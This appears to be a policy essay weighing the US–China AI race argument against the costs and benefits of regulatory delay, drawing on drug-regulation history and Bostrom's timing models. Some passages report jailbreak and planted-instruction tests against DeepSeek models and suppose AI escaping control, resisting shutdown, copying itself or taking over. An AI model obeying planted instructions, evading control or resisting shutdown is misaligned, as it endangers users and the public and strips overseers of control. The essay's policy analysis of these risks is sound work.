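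The lost-lead argument also applies to careless American companies. If Anthropic slowed down alone and OpenAI or Google took over, the new leader would score 0.4 to 0.65 points lower than Anthropic. If xAI took over, the drop would be 2.0 points, slightly more than if Z.ai did. An American law could prevent this by binding xAI too, but it could do much less about Z.ai.

The index has limits, several of which may put Chinese companies at a disadvantage. It relies mostly on public information, so the reviewers often could not tell whether a company did little or just disclosed little. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the institute's survey. Some indicators track whether a company reports to the G7, which China does not belong to, or has signed an EU code of practice. Another tracks whether it endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which the institute itself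 had organised. The index also leaves out Moonshot, which developed China's best open-weight model and might be the company closest to taking the lead.

The reviewers also could not compare the security of model weights, because companies rarely disclose what they spend on it. This gap matters because a developer loses its lead, even without slowing down, if a rival steals its best model.

Direct tests of models avoid some of these problems. In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. When testers used a common trick for defeating safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. AI agents built on it were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. DeepSeek's models also repeated misleading Communist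 Party narratives four times as often as the American models did.

Those differences are large, but the test is more than a year old, covers only one Chinese company and comes from a government that wants customers to choose American models. DeepSeek is also the lowest-scoring of the three Chinese companies in the index. In the area that includes resistance to misuse, Z.ai and Alibaba each received a C-, just below OpenAI and Google but above Meta.

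### Whose government uses the models

American developers have moved closer to their own military. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed their bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. xAI has promised to supply armed forces "without ideological constraints". Reviewers criticised Anthropic over a reported link between its technology and an American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed many civilians. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that the use did not violate the company's limits because a human had made the final decision.

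American officials accuse DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba of supporting China's army. Z.ai and Alibaba deny it. Even if every accusation were true, working for an army would not make these companies very different from their American competitors.

A bigger difference is what a company can refuse to do for its government. Anthropic rejected the Pentagon's terms, sued when the Pentagon retaliated, and won one of its two cases. A Chinese company that publicly refused to help the security services would have little hope of beating them in court. The Chinese government already requires chatbots to protect its political position. Social Europe's *The global AI race* (2023) argued that authoritarian governments intend to use AI for surveillance and repression and are unlikely to follow European rules voluntarily. People can fear a Chinese lead for this reason without believing that Chinese engineers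 are careless.

### How competition changes careful companies

Companies can become less careful during a race. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Anthropic replaced its commitment with a promise to consider a pause, depending partly on what its competitors do. One reviewer thought this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

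Even the best companies have gaps in their testing. None of the nine companies ran controlled trials to measure how much its flagship model helps people cause harm. OpenAI said outside testers finished only after its own staff had been using the model widely for some time.

The grades were worst for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of much more capable AI. Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F. Amodei is right that Anthropic does more about alignment than its Chinese rivals, but the reviewers thought no company was doing nearly enough.

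### Whether the leader or the pace matters more

Who leads matters most if the main danger is that a government will misuse AI. A dictatorship with a large lead could spy on its citizens or threaten its neighbours whether it took two years or five to gain that lead. If the main danger is that humans will lose control of AI, the pace may matter more, because even a careful developer needs time to learn how to control a new system.

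The percentages in this table are invented, but they illustrate the difference:

| | Fast development | Slow development |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful leader** | State misuse 5%; loss of control 20% | State misuse 4%; loss of control 5% |
| **Careless leader** | State misuse 25%; loss of control 30% | State misuse 24%; loss of control 15% |

Suppose a careful developer leads and everyone is moving fast. A rule slows the careful developer, but a careless foreign rival then has a 20% chance of taking the lead. The rule does not bind that rival, so it keeps moving fast. The risk of losing control is then 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%, half the risk without the rule. But the risk of state misuse rises from 5% to 8.2%.

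The rule increases the risk of losing control only if the chance of losing the lead is above 60%. It increases the risk of state misuse once that chance is above about 5%. Someone who considers the two harms equally bad and adds the risks together would accept the rule if the chance of losing the lead were no more than about 35%. So two people could agree on every fact about China and still disagree about the rule, because one worries more about losing control and the other about state misuse.

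Different numbers can support either side. If a careful leader in a hurry had only an 8% risk of losing control of AI, the rule would increase the risk of losing control once the chance of losing the lead exceeded 12%. People who think alignment is fairly easy for a competent company hold roughly this position. But if the rival were no worse than the leader at controlling AI, the rule could not increase the risk. The D+ and F grades suggest that American and Chinese developers differ less on existential safety than on testing or transparency, though grades cannot be converted into probabilities.

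Bauschard sees a contradiction in Amodei's essay. Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, but when he turns to China, he assumes that the same systems will obey the state that built them. The two fears are compatible, since nobody knows which will come true, but we can't simply add the two risks together, because a government can misuse only an AI that obeys it. The less likely it is that anyone can control a very capable AI, the less it matters which government built it.

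*AI 2027*, a well-known scenario by Kokotajlo and other forecasters, has two endings, both with an American company ahead. If the company slows down, the results are extremely good, but if it keeps racing, AI takes over. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* dismisses the scenario as "speculative science fiction", and it is no evidence that racing would end this way. But it does show that insisting America must lead doesn't answer people who think the leader itself may fail.

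### The objection that race talk creates the race

Some researchers think the lost-lead argument helps bring about the situation it describes. In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of an actual race from those of talking about one. They warned that either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely, and looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) similarly argued that the real danger to a country is that belief in a race will lead everyone to use unsafe AI, not that the country will fall behind.

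This could happen even if neither country wanted a race at first. American officials say China is racing, so they oppose safety rules and restrict chip exports. Chinese officials see faster American development and a chip blockade, so they spend more on AI and chips. American officials then cite that spending as proof that China is racing. The weakened pause pledges fit this pattern, as does the experiment in which participants often copied a competitor's unsafe choices.

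In a 2025 paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, ÓhÉigeartaigh questioned whether China was racing at all. He found little evidence that its government was trying to reach superintelligence before the United States, rather than to spread useful AI through its economy. If he was right, American companies were giving up safety to beat China to a goal it was not racing to reach.

China did announce in 2017, as CNAS noted, that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. That goal is compatible with ÓhÉigeartaigh's view, because a country can lead in factories, robots and cheap models without trying to build superintelligence first. But Chinese companies have stayed within months of the best American models, and a government that is not racing now could start later with the same companies and data centres.

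Bauschard adds that succeeding in the race could cause a war. He cites a March 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Beijing might attack Taiwan or disrupt American development if it thought American companies were close to human-level AI, so as to act before the advantage became permanent. This is a serious problem for Anthropic's hope of a one-to-two-year lead, because a longer lead would give American developers more time for safety work but also give China more reason to act before they finished.

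The usual reply is that trusting a rival without checking is dangerous. The United States may take risks for nothing if it wrongly assumes that China is racing, but if it makes the opposite mistake, it may find out only after China has pulled ahead. Bauschard partly accepts this, agreeing that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues and that it needs weapons and cyber defences to match China's. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent goes further, calling an American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people are using for cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

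This reply is a good reason to watch Chinese developers closely and to avoid a long slowdown by one country, but not to reject a rule that causes a two-week delay or to exaggerate what China is doing. A government can prepare for a race without telling its companies that safety work is optional.

### What Chinese officials say

Chinese officials present their country as the side that wants cooperation. After Amodei's September essay, the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance, Chen reported. Xin Qiang, a scholar of American politics at Fudan University, told Chen that AI governance should not be used to lock in existing advantages or hold back other countries.

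During his visit to Washington that month, President Xi Jinping said that AI must develop under human control, whereas Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi asked the two countries to work together on AI's security risks, while Trump opposed global regulation.

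These statements deserve the same suspicion as American ones. China is behind and would gain if the United States slowed down and stopped restricting chip exports, so it has another motive for calling for restraint. The calls may still be sincere, since China's leaders have obvious reasons to fear an AI that nobody, including the Communist Party, controls. The calls would be much more convincing if China offered to let foreigners inspect its data centres.

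### What an agreement would have to verify

An agreement by both countries to slow down would change the risks in the table as well as the lead. A careless rival that still took the lead would be developing AI slowly, and in the invented figures its risk of losing control would be 15%, lower than the 20% for a careful leader in a hurry. The risk of state misuse would still be high, at 24%, so people who mainly fear Chinese power would still care who was ahead.

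Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have all supported the option of a slowdown or pause, but the Future of Life Institute points out that they attach many conditions. Companies in several countries, including China, would have to stop at the same time, on identical terms that outsiders could verify. None of the three has promised to stop first, and they have not specified what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

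Large training runs are probably the easiest thing to verify, because they need many advanced chips in data centres that use a lot of electricity. Inspectors would not have to find every chip. Suppose that training a prohibited model takes 100,000 chips three months. A country that hid 10,000 chips would need 30 months, which would give inspectors and spies more time to notice. But if its engineers learned to train the same model with half the computing power, it would need only 15 months. Negotiators would therefore have to tighten the limits as methods improved.

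It is much harder to check how a company uses a model internally. From outside, a data centre where AI agents are designing the next model looks much like one where they are answering customers' questions. Inspectors would need to see a company's records or be stationed in its offices to verify the kind of waiting period Amodei proposes. Neither government is likely to welcome the other's inspectors, partly because they could learn trade secrets. This supports Lifland's preference for limiting the computing power companies use for AI research, at least in an agreement between rivals.

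Both sides would also have to trust the tests. If a treaty allowed only models that could not help make biological weapons, each country would want to see the other's results. But a hostile government might learn from detailed results which abilities to look for. Evaluators could reduce this risk by agreeing on a test in advance and reporting only whether a model had passed.

### What the two governments have agreed so far

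After the Washington summit in September 2026, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are almost identical, though the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces.

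A hotline between Washington and Beijing could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, though it would not slow either country's AI development. If AI agents escaped from an American company's test and began shutting down Chinese hospitals, China might take it for a deliberate attack. An immediate call from Washington might persuade Beijing that it was an accident, especially if the call included technical details that helped Chinese engineers stop the agents. But if the United States had ever used the hotline to disguise an attack, China might be suspicious when it reported a real accident.

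Bessent described more ambitious plans on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. Shared methods would help any later agreement, because neither country can verify the other's tests without knowing what they measure. But Bessent also said the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

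A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. It was also unclear how serious an incident had to be to trigger an alert. If each government decides this for itself, the one with more to hide can set a higher threshold.

After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, AsiaOne reported. He insisted that this had nothing to do with competition, and he may be right, since neither army would give up much by promising it. But a promise about who makes the final decision is very hard to check, because an officer counts as involved whether they have ten seconds to approve a target chosen by an AI or spend an hour examining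 the evidence.

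## What delay costs and what it buys

A rule that slows AI can do harm even if no rival takes the lead, because people wait longer for whatever AI would have given them. A medicine that arrives a year late can't help patients who died in the meantime. Opponents of regulation usually have this kind of delay in mind. Supporters worry more about how long a government waits to regulate. While it waits, developers may release models that nobody has had to test.

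Each side tends to count only one kind of delay. If a legislature debates for two years and then passes a law that holds back each new model for three months, an opponent will complain about the three months and a supporter about the two years. Comparing the two delays requires knowing how much good the models would have done in those three months and how likely an untested model was to cause a disaster in those two years.

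### The error that few people see

A regulator can err by approving something harmful or by holding back something good. The harm from approving a bad drug is easier to see, because doctors can identify the victims and journalists can interview them. When a regulator holds back a good drug, patients die of the disease they already had, and their families seldom learn that a treatment existed.

Officials notice which error gets them into trouble. Seidman's *Protection or Overprotection in Drug Regulation?* quotes Alexander Schmidt, who ran the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the 1970s. Schmidt said that Congress had held too many hearings on drug approvals to count, but that he was "unable to find one instance" of a hearing on a failure to approve a drug.

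Communications of the ACM's *Counterpoint*, an opinion article from the late 2010s, applies this argument to AI. It cites an estimate that slow approval of the ulcer drug misoprostol led to up to 15,000 deaths, and a model in which a 5% regulatory delay to driverless cars causes 15,500 additional deaths. The second figure rests on the assumption that the cars would be much safer than human drivers. If early versions were not, a delay could save lives.

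Successful prevention is also hard to see. If a test stops a model from helping someone make a pathogen, nobody will ever know that it prevented an epidemic.

### What happened to new drugs after 1962

Before 1962, an American company had to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, and it could sell the drug unless the agency objected within a set time. That year, Congress also required proof that the drug worked, removed the time limit and gave the FDA control over tests on people.

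Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that companies introduced an average of 41.5 new chemical compounds a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Using earlier data on the size of the drug market, he predicted that they would have introduced about 41 a year under the old law, so he attributed the whole drop to the new one.

Fewer drugs would be no loss if the missing ones were useless. Peltzman reasoned that doctors gradually stop prescribing a drug that doesn't work, so sales of useless drugs should fall after a few years. Sales of drugs introduced before 1962 held up about as well as sales of later ones, which suggested that few of the earlier drugs had been useless.

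He estimated that consumers lost $300 million to $400 million a year in benefits from the missing drugs, and about $50 million more because established drugs faced less competition. Consumers also wasted less on ineffective drugs, but that saving was below $75 million even under pessimistic assumptions. The overall loss was comparable to a tax of 5% to 10% on prescription drugs.

Other things had changed in the same years. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, pointed out that researchers might have used up the easier discoveries, and that companies and doctors had become more cautious after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects when pregnant women took it. To separate the law's effect from these other causes, they compared the United States with Britain, which did not require formal proof of effectiveness until 1971.

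Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If everything except the American law affected both countries equally, the law roughly doubled the cost of developing a drug. Detailed estimates of its effect ranged from a 1.8-fold to a 2.3-fold increase, which would explain more than a third of the total rise in costs. Grabowski and colleagues chose assumptions meant to understate the law's effect. Peltzman was therefore probably right that the law held back new drugs, but wrong to blame it for the whole drop.

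The FDA replied at the time that the number of important new drugs had not fallen, and that Americans had every significant drug known to be safe and effective. Seidman calls the second claim close to a tautology, because the FDA decided what counted as known. Critics named practolol, a heart drug available in Britain that suited some patients who could not tolerate the American alternative, but its maker withdrew the tablets in the mid-1970s after they had damaged some patients' eyes.

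### Where AI differs from drugs

Peltzman's method works because doctors learn from experience, and he conceded that it was inadequate for unusually harmful drugs. The method would be useless for a catastrophe that left nobody alive to learn from it.

Doctors could stop prescribing thalidomide, though they could not undo the harm it had already done to children. But a developer cannot withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, and an AI that had escaped human control might resist being shut down. A bad drug mostly harms patients and their children, whereas an epidemic that someone started with an AI's help could kill people who have never used AI.

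Other differences make delay more harmful for AI than for drugs. According to rough figures that Grabowski and colleagues used, the average FDA approval took seven months in 1962 and 27 months after 1967. A drug is just as useful after a 27-month wait, but an AI model would be several generations out of date. AI may also speed up medical research, in which case holding back one model could delay many drugs.

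### When a delay is worth its cost

The costs and benefits of a delay fit into a simple condition. A delay of t months pays if

Δp × L > b × t.

Here Δp is the reduction in the probability of a catastrophe, L is the loss the catastrophe would cause, and b is the benefit people would get from each month of having the technology. As an illustration, if the loss equals 1,200 months of benefit, reducing the probability by one percentage point is worth 12 months of benefit, so it justifies a delay of up to 12 months.

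The result changes completely if developers don't use the time for safety work. The table shows what a six-month delay might achieve, in months of benefit:

| What happens during the six months | Change in risk | Value of that change | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers work on safety throughout | Falls by 1 point | +12 | +6 |
| They work on safety half the time | Falls by 0.5 points | +6 | 0 |
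| They wait for an official to read a form | None | 0 | −6 |
| They wait, and a careless rival takes the lead | Rises by 0.5 points | −6 | −12 |

Generic drugs show how a queue can cause delay for little gain. They copy drugs that patients have already taken for years, so the FDA has much less to learn about them. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) reports that the median generic approval still took 42 months in 2015. The FDA later increased its generic approvals from 54 a month before May 2017 to 73 a month over the next two years. An AI regulator with too few testers could create the same kind of queue, and hiring more would shorten it without weakening the tests.

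The condition shows whether a delay is better than none, but not how long it should be. Suppose safety work reduces the risk by 0.6 points in the first three months and by 0.2 points in the next three. The full six-month delay meets the condition because the reduction in risk is equivalent to 9.6 months of benefit, more than the six months lost. But the second three months add only 2.4 months of benefit, less than the three months lost, so it would be better to stop after three.

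The same calculation applies to delay in making a rule. If each month without a rule adds 0.05 points of avoidable risk, waiting a year does as much harm as losing 7.2 months of benefit. Legislators should therefore wait a year only if they expect what they learn in that time to prevent more than 7.2 months of needless delay.

### How much the distant future matters

The 1,200-month figure strongly affects these results, and people disagree enormously about what it should be. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has defended two very different ways of counting. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he counts everyone who might ever live. He conservatively assumes that if people settled the stars in our part of the universe, each star might support ten billion of them. Even so, every second of delay means losing more than ten trillion potential lives.

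Bostrom nonetheless argues against haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades loses only a tiny fraction of the possible future, while extinction loses all of it. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

This argument supports safety more than it supports delay. By the same arithmetic, a pause that raised the risk of extinction by a thousandth of a percentage point would do as much harm as 10,000 years of waiting. Anyone who accepts this reasoning therefore has to take the lost-lead argument very seriously.

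Waiting also leaves humanity exposed to other dangers, such as nuclear war. If those dangers had a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year, a year's pause would have to reduce the risk from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points to lower the overall risk of extinction. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the two kinds of risk and finds that accepting a risk of a few percent from AI could easily be rational for humanity.

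### Why existing people might want to hurry

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only people alive today. He compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would increase life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. But if it extended life by only 20 years, the cut-off would be 33%.

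The choice becomes more realistic when people can wait for safer technology. In Bostrom's basic model, the chance of disaster starts at p₀ and safety work reduces it by a constant fraction, g, each year. People's annual death rate is m₀ before a successful launch (1/40) and m₁ afterwards (1/1,400). The best time to wait is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)], where r = −ln(1 − g).

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting isn't worthwhile. The formula gives these results:

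| Initial risk | Risk falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

A long delay makes sense only if the initial risk is high and safety work progresses at a moderate pace. If the work is very slow, people would die waiting for little improvement, and if it is very fast, it will be finished soon and a long delay is unnecessary.

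Many people would reject the model's result. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch under the model is after 9.4 years, with a 19% chance of killing everyone. That gamble looks good because of the prospect of 1,400 years of life. Someone who doubted that prospect would wait longer, as would someone who expected other medical progress to slow ageing, because fewer people would then die during the wait.

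With these life expectancies, each year of waiting loses about 34 years of life per person when the launch is nearly safe. Reducing the risk by one percentage point adds 14 years, so it justifies a delay of about five months. In *Astronomical Waste*, the same reduction justifies a delay of ten million years, mostly because that calculation includes people who don't yet exist.

In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view, or the one he would endorse all things considered, so he has not simply changed his mind. Governments usually care more about current citizens than about people a million years from now, but few ignore future generations completely. Their answer would presumably lie between five months and ten million years, a range too wide to help legislators much.

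Bostrom's more practical 2026 paper recommends reaching dangerous AI capabilities quickly and then pausing before full deployment, often for months or a few years. Before a system with those capabilities exists, researchers can study only weaker ones. Once they have it, they can test it directly and use it to help with safety work, so Bostrom expects rapid safety progress for weeks or months and slower progress after that. His advice fits waiting periods for finished models, such as those Amodei proposes, better than an early pause in research.

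The advice works only if developers can stop at the right moment. Moving quickly leaves less time to pass the laws or reach the agreements that would make them stop, and a company with competitors close behind may not stop voluntarily.

### Whether a pause ends in a jump

Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause could backfire. One is that engineers keep improving chips and methods while companies are barred from training more capable models. When the pause ends, developers use these improvements at once. If the improvements triple the effective computing power available for training each year, the first model after a two-year pause could use nine times as much as the last one before it. People would have had no chance to learn from the weaker models in between.

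If improvements accumulated at full speed during the pause, the powerful model would arrive at about the same time as without it. But progress would probably be slower, because companies buy fewer chips if they cannot use them, and some new methods come from experience with the largest models. If progress continued at half speed, the two-year pause would delay the powerful model by one year. Nobody has paused AI development long enough to find out how much a pause would slow progress.

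A government can also end a pause gradually. It could first allow three times the previous computing power, then allow nine times only after developers had tested the models built at the first step. Limiting computing power for AI research, which Lifland prefers, would also slow improvements in methods. In this example, only about a third more computing power would accumulate during a three-month waiting period, so the objection hardly applies to short delays.

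The case against delay is much stronger for long pauses that don't restrict chips. Bostrom warns that a pause might last until dangerous models could run on ordinary consumer hardware, when no government could control them. He also worries that a temporary pause could become permanent, because officials could keep deciding that it was too early to lift it. An expiry date would force them to justify extending it.

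### The costs of regulating late

Waiting for better evidence has its own problem, which the British scholar David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, a government can easily change its course but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, companies and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. For example, a hospital that has reorganised its staff around an AI model can't stop using it within a week.

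Rules also become hard to change. Peltzman thought the 1962 law harmed the consumers it was supposed to protect, but he saw no sign that political support for it was weakening. Collingridge's dilemma is therefore a better argument for early rules that legislators can easily correct than for an elaborate licensing system. Collingridge favoured decisions people could reverse once they discovered a mistake.

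Governments that wait often end up acting just after an accident, when they have little time to think. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959 about expensive drugs that did not work well, but Peltzman doubts that Congress would have passed the 1962 law if thalidomide had not caused birth defects. The law's requirement that drugs be proven effective had little to do with that harm. Thalidomide was an effective sedative, and Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had already kept it off the American market under the old law. In the Cato Institute's *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, Charles Hooper and David Henderson cite two drug researchers who believe the new law would not have kept it off.

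But the law did deal with one gap. Seidman reports that more than 2.5 million "experimental" thalidomide tablets had gone to 1,200 American doctors, who did not have to tell patients that the drug was experimental. Ten women who took these tablets early in pregnancy had babies with deformities. The new law required companies to submit a testing plan before sending out experimental drugs, and it required patients' consent.

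After an AI disaster, legislators would probably turn to a bill that had already been drafted. Some of its provisions might address the disaster, but others might serve a cause that predates it. This is a reason to debate emergency powers before a disaster happens.

### Rules that wait for signs of danger

A conditional rule is meant to reduce both kinds of delay. Legislators decide in advance which signs of danger will trigger it and what developers must then do, but it doesn't restrict developers until those signs appear. The trigger might be a test in which a model substantially helps novices make a pathogen, or a model copying itself to an outside computer without permission.

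Bostrom's 2026 paper supports this approach. When tests can reveal how dangerous a system is, a policy that responds to the results does better than a fixed launch date. In his model, a system with a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe fails half of its tests, and one with a 5% chance fails one in 20. If both kinds are equally likely at first, one failure raises the probability that the system is the dangerous kind from 50% to 91%. Three passes in a row lower it from 50% to 13%, so a pass is weaker evidence than a failure.

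The advantage over a general delay depends on how common dangerous models are and how good the tests are. Take a six-month delay that reduces the risk from a dangerous model by five points, worth 60 months of benefit in the earlier illustration, but does nothing for a harmless one. The table assumes that the test wrongly flags 10% of harmless models. It gives the average net gain per model, in months of benefit:

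| Share of models that are dangerous | Delay every model | Delay flagged models; test catches 80% of dangerous ones | Delay flagged models; test catches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| 30% | 12 | 12.5 | 7.7 |

If dangerous models are rare, even a mediocre test is better than delaying every model. If they are common, a mediocre test misses too many, so it is safer to delay every model until the tests improve.

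A conditional rule therefore still requires some regulation now. Testers need access to developers' models before any model meets the trigger. Legislators also need to specify who decides whether a model has met it and what would end the delay. Companies' conditional pledges are a poor substitute, since several leading developers have weakened theirs under competitive pressure. Bostrom thinks rules based on safety standards may be better than a ban in theory, but officials could find it hard to define the standards precisely enough.

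The first clear sign might also come too late, so legislators have to set the trigger well below the level they fear. If a dangerous ability doubles every four months and officials need eight months to act, the trigger should be no higher than a quarter of that level.
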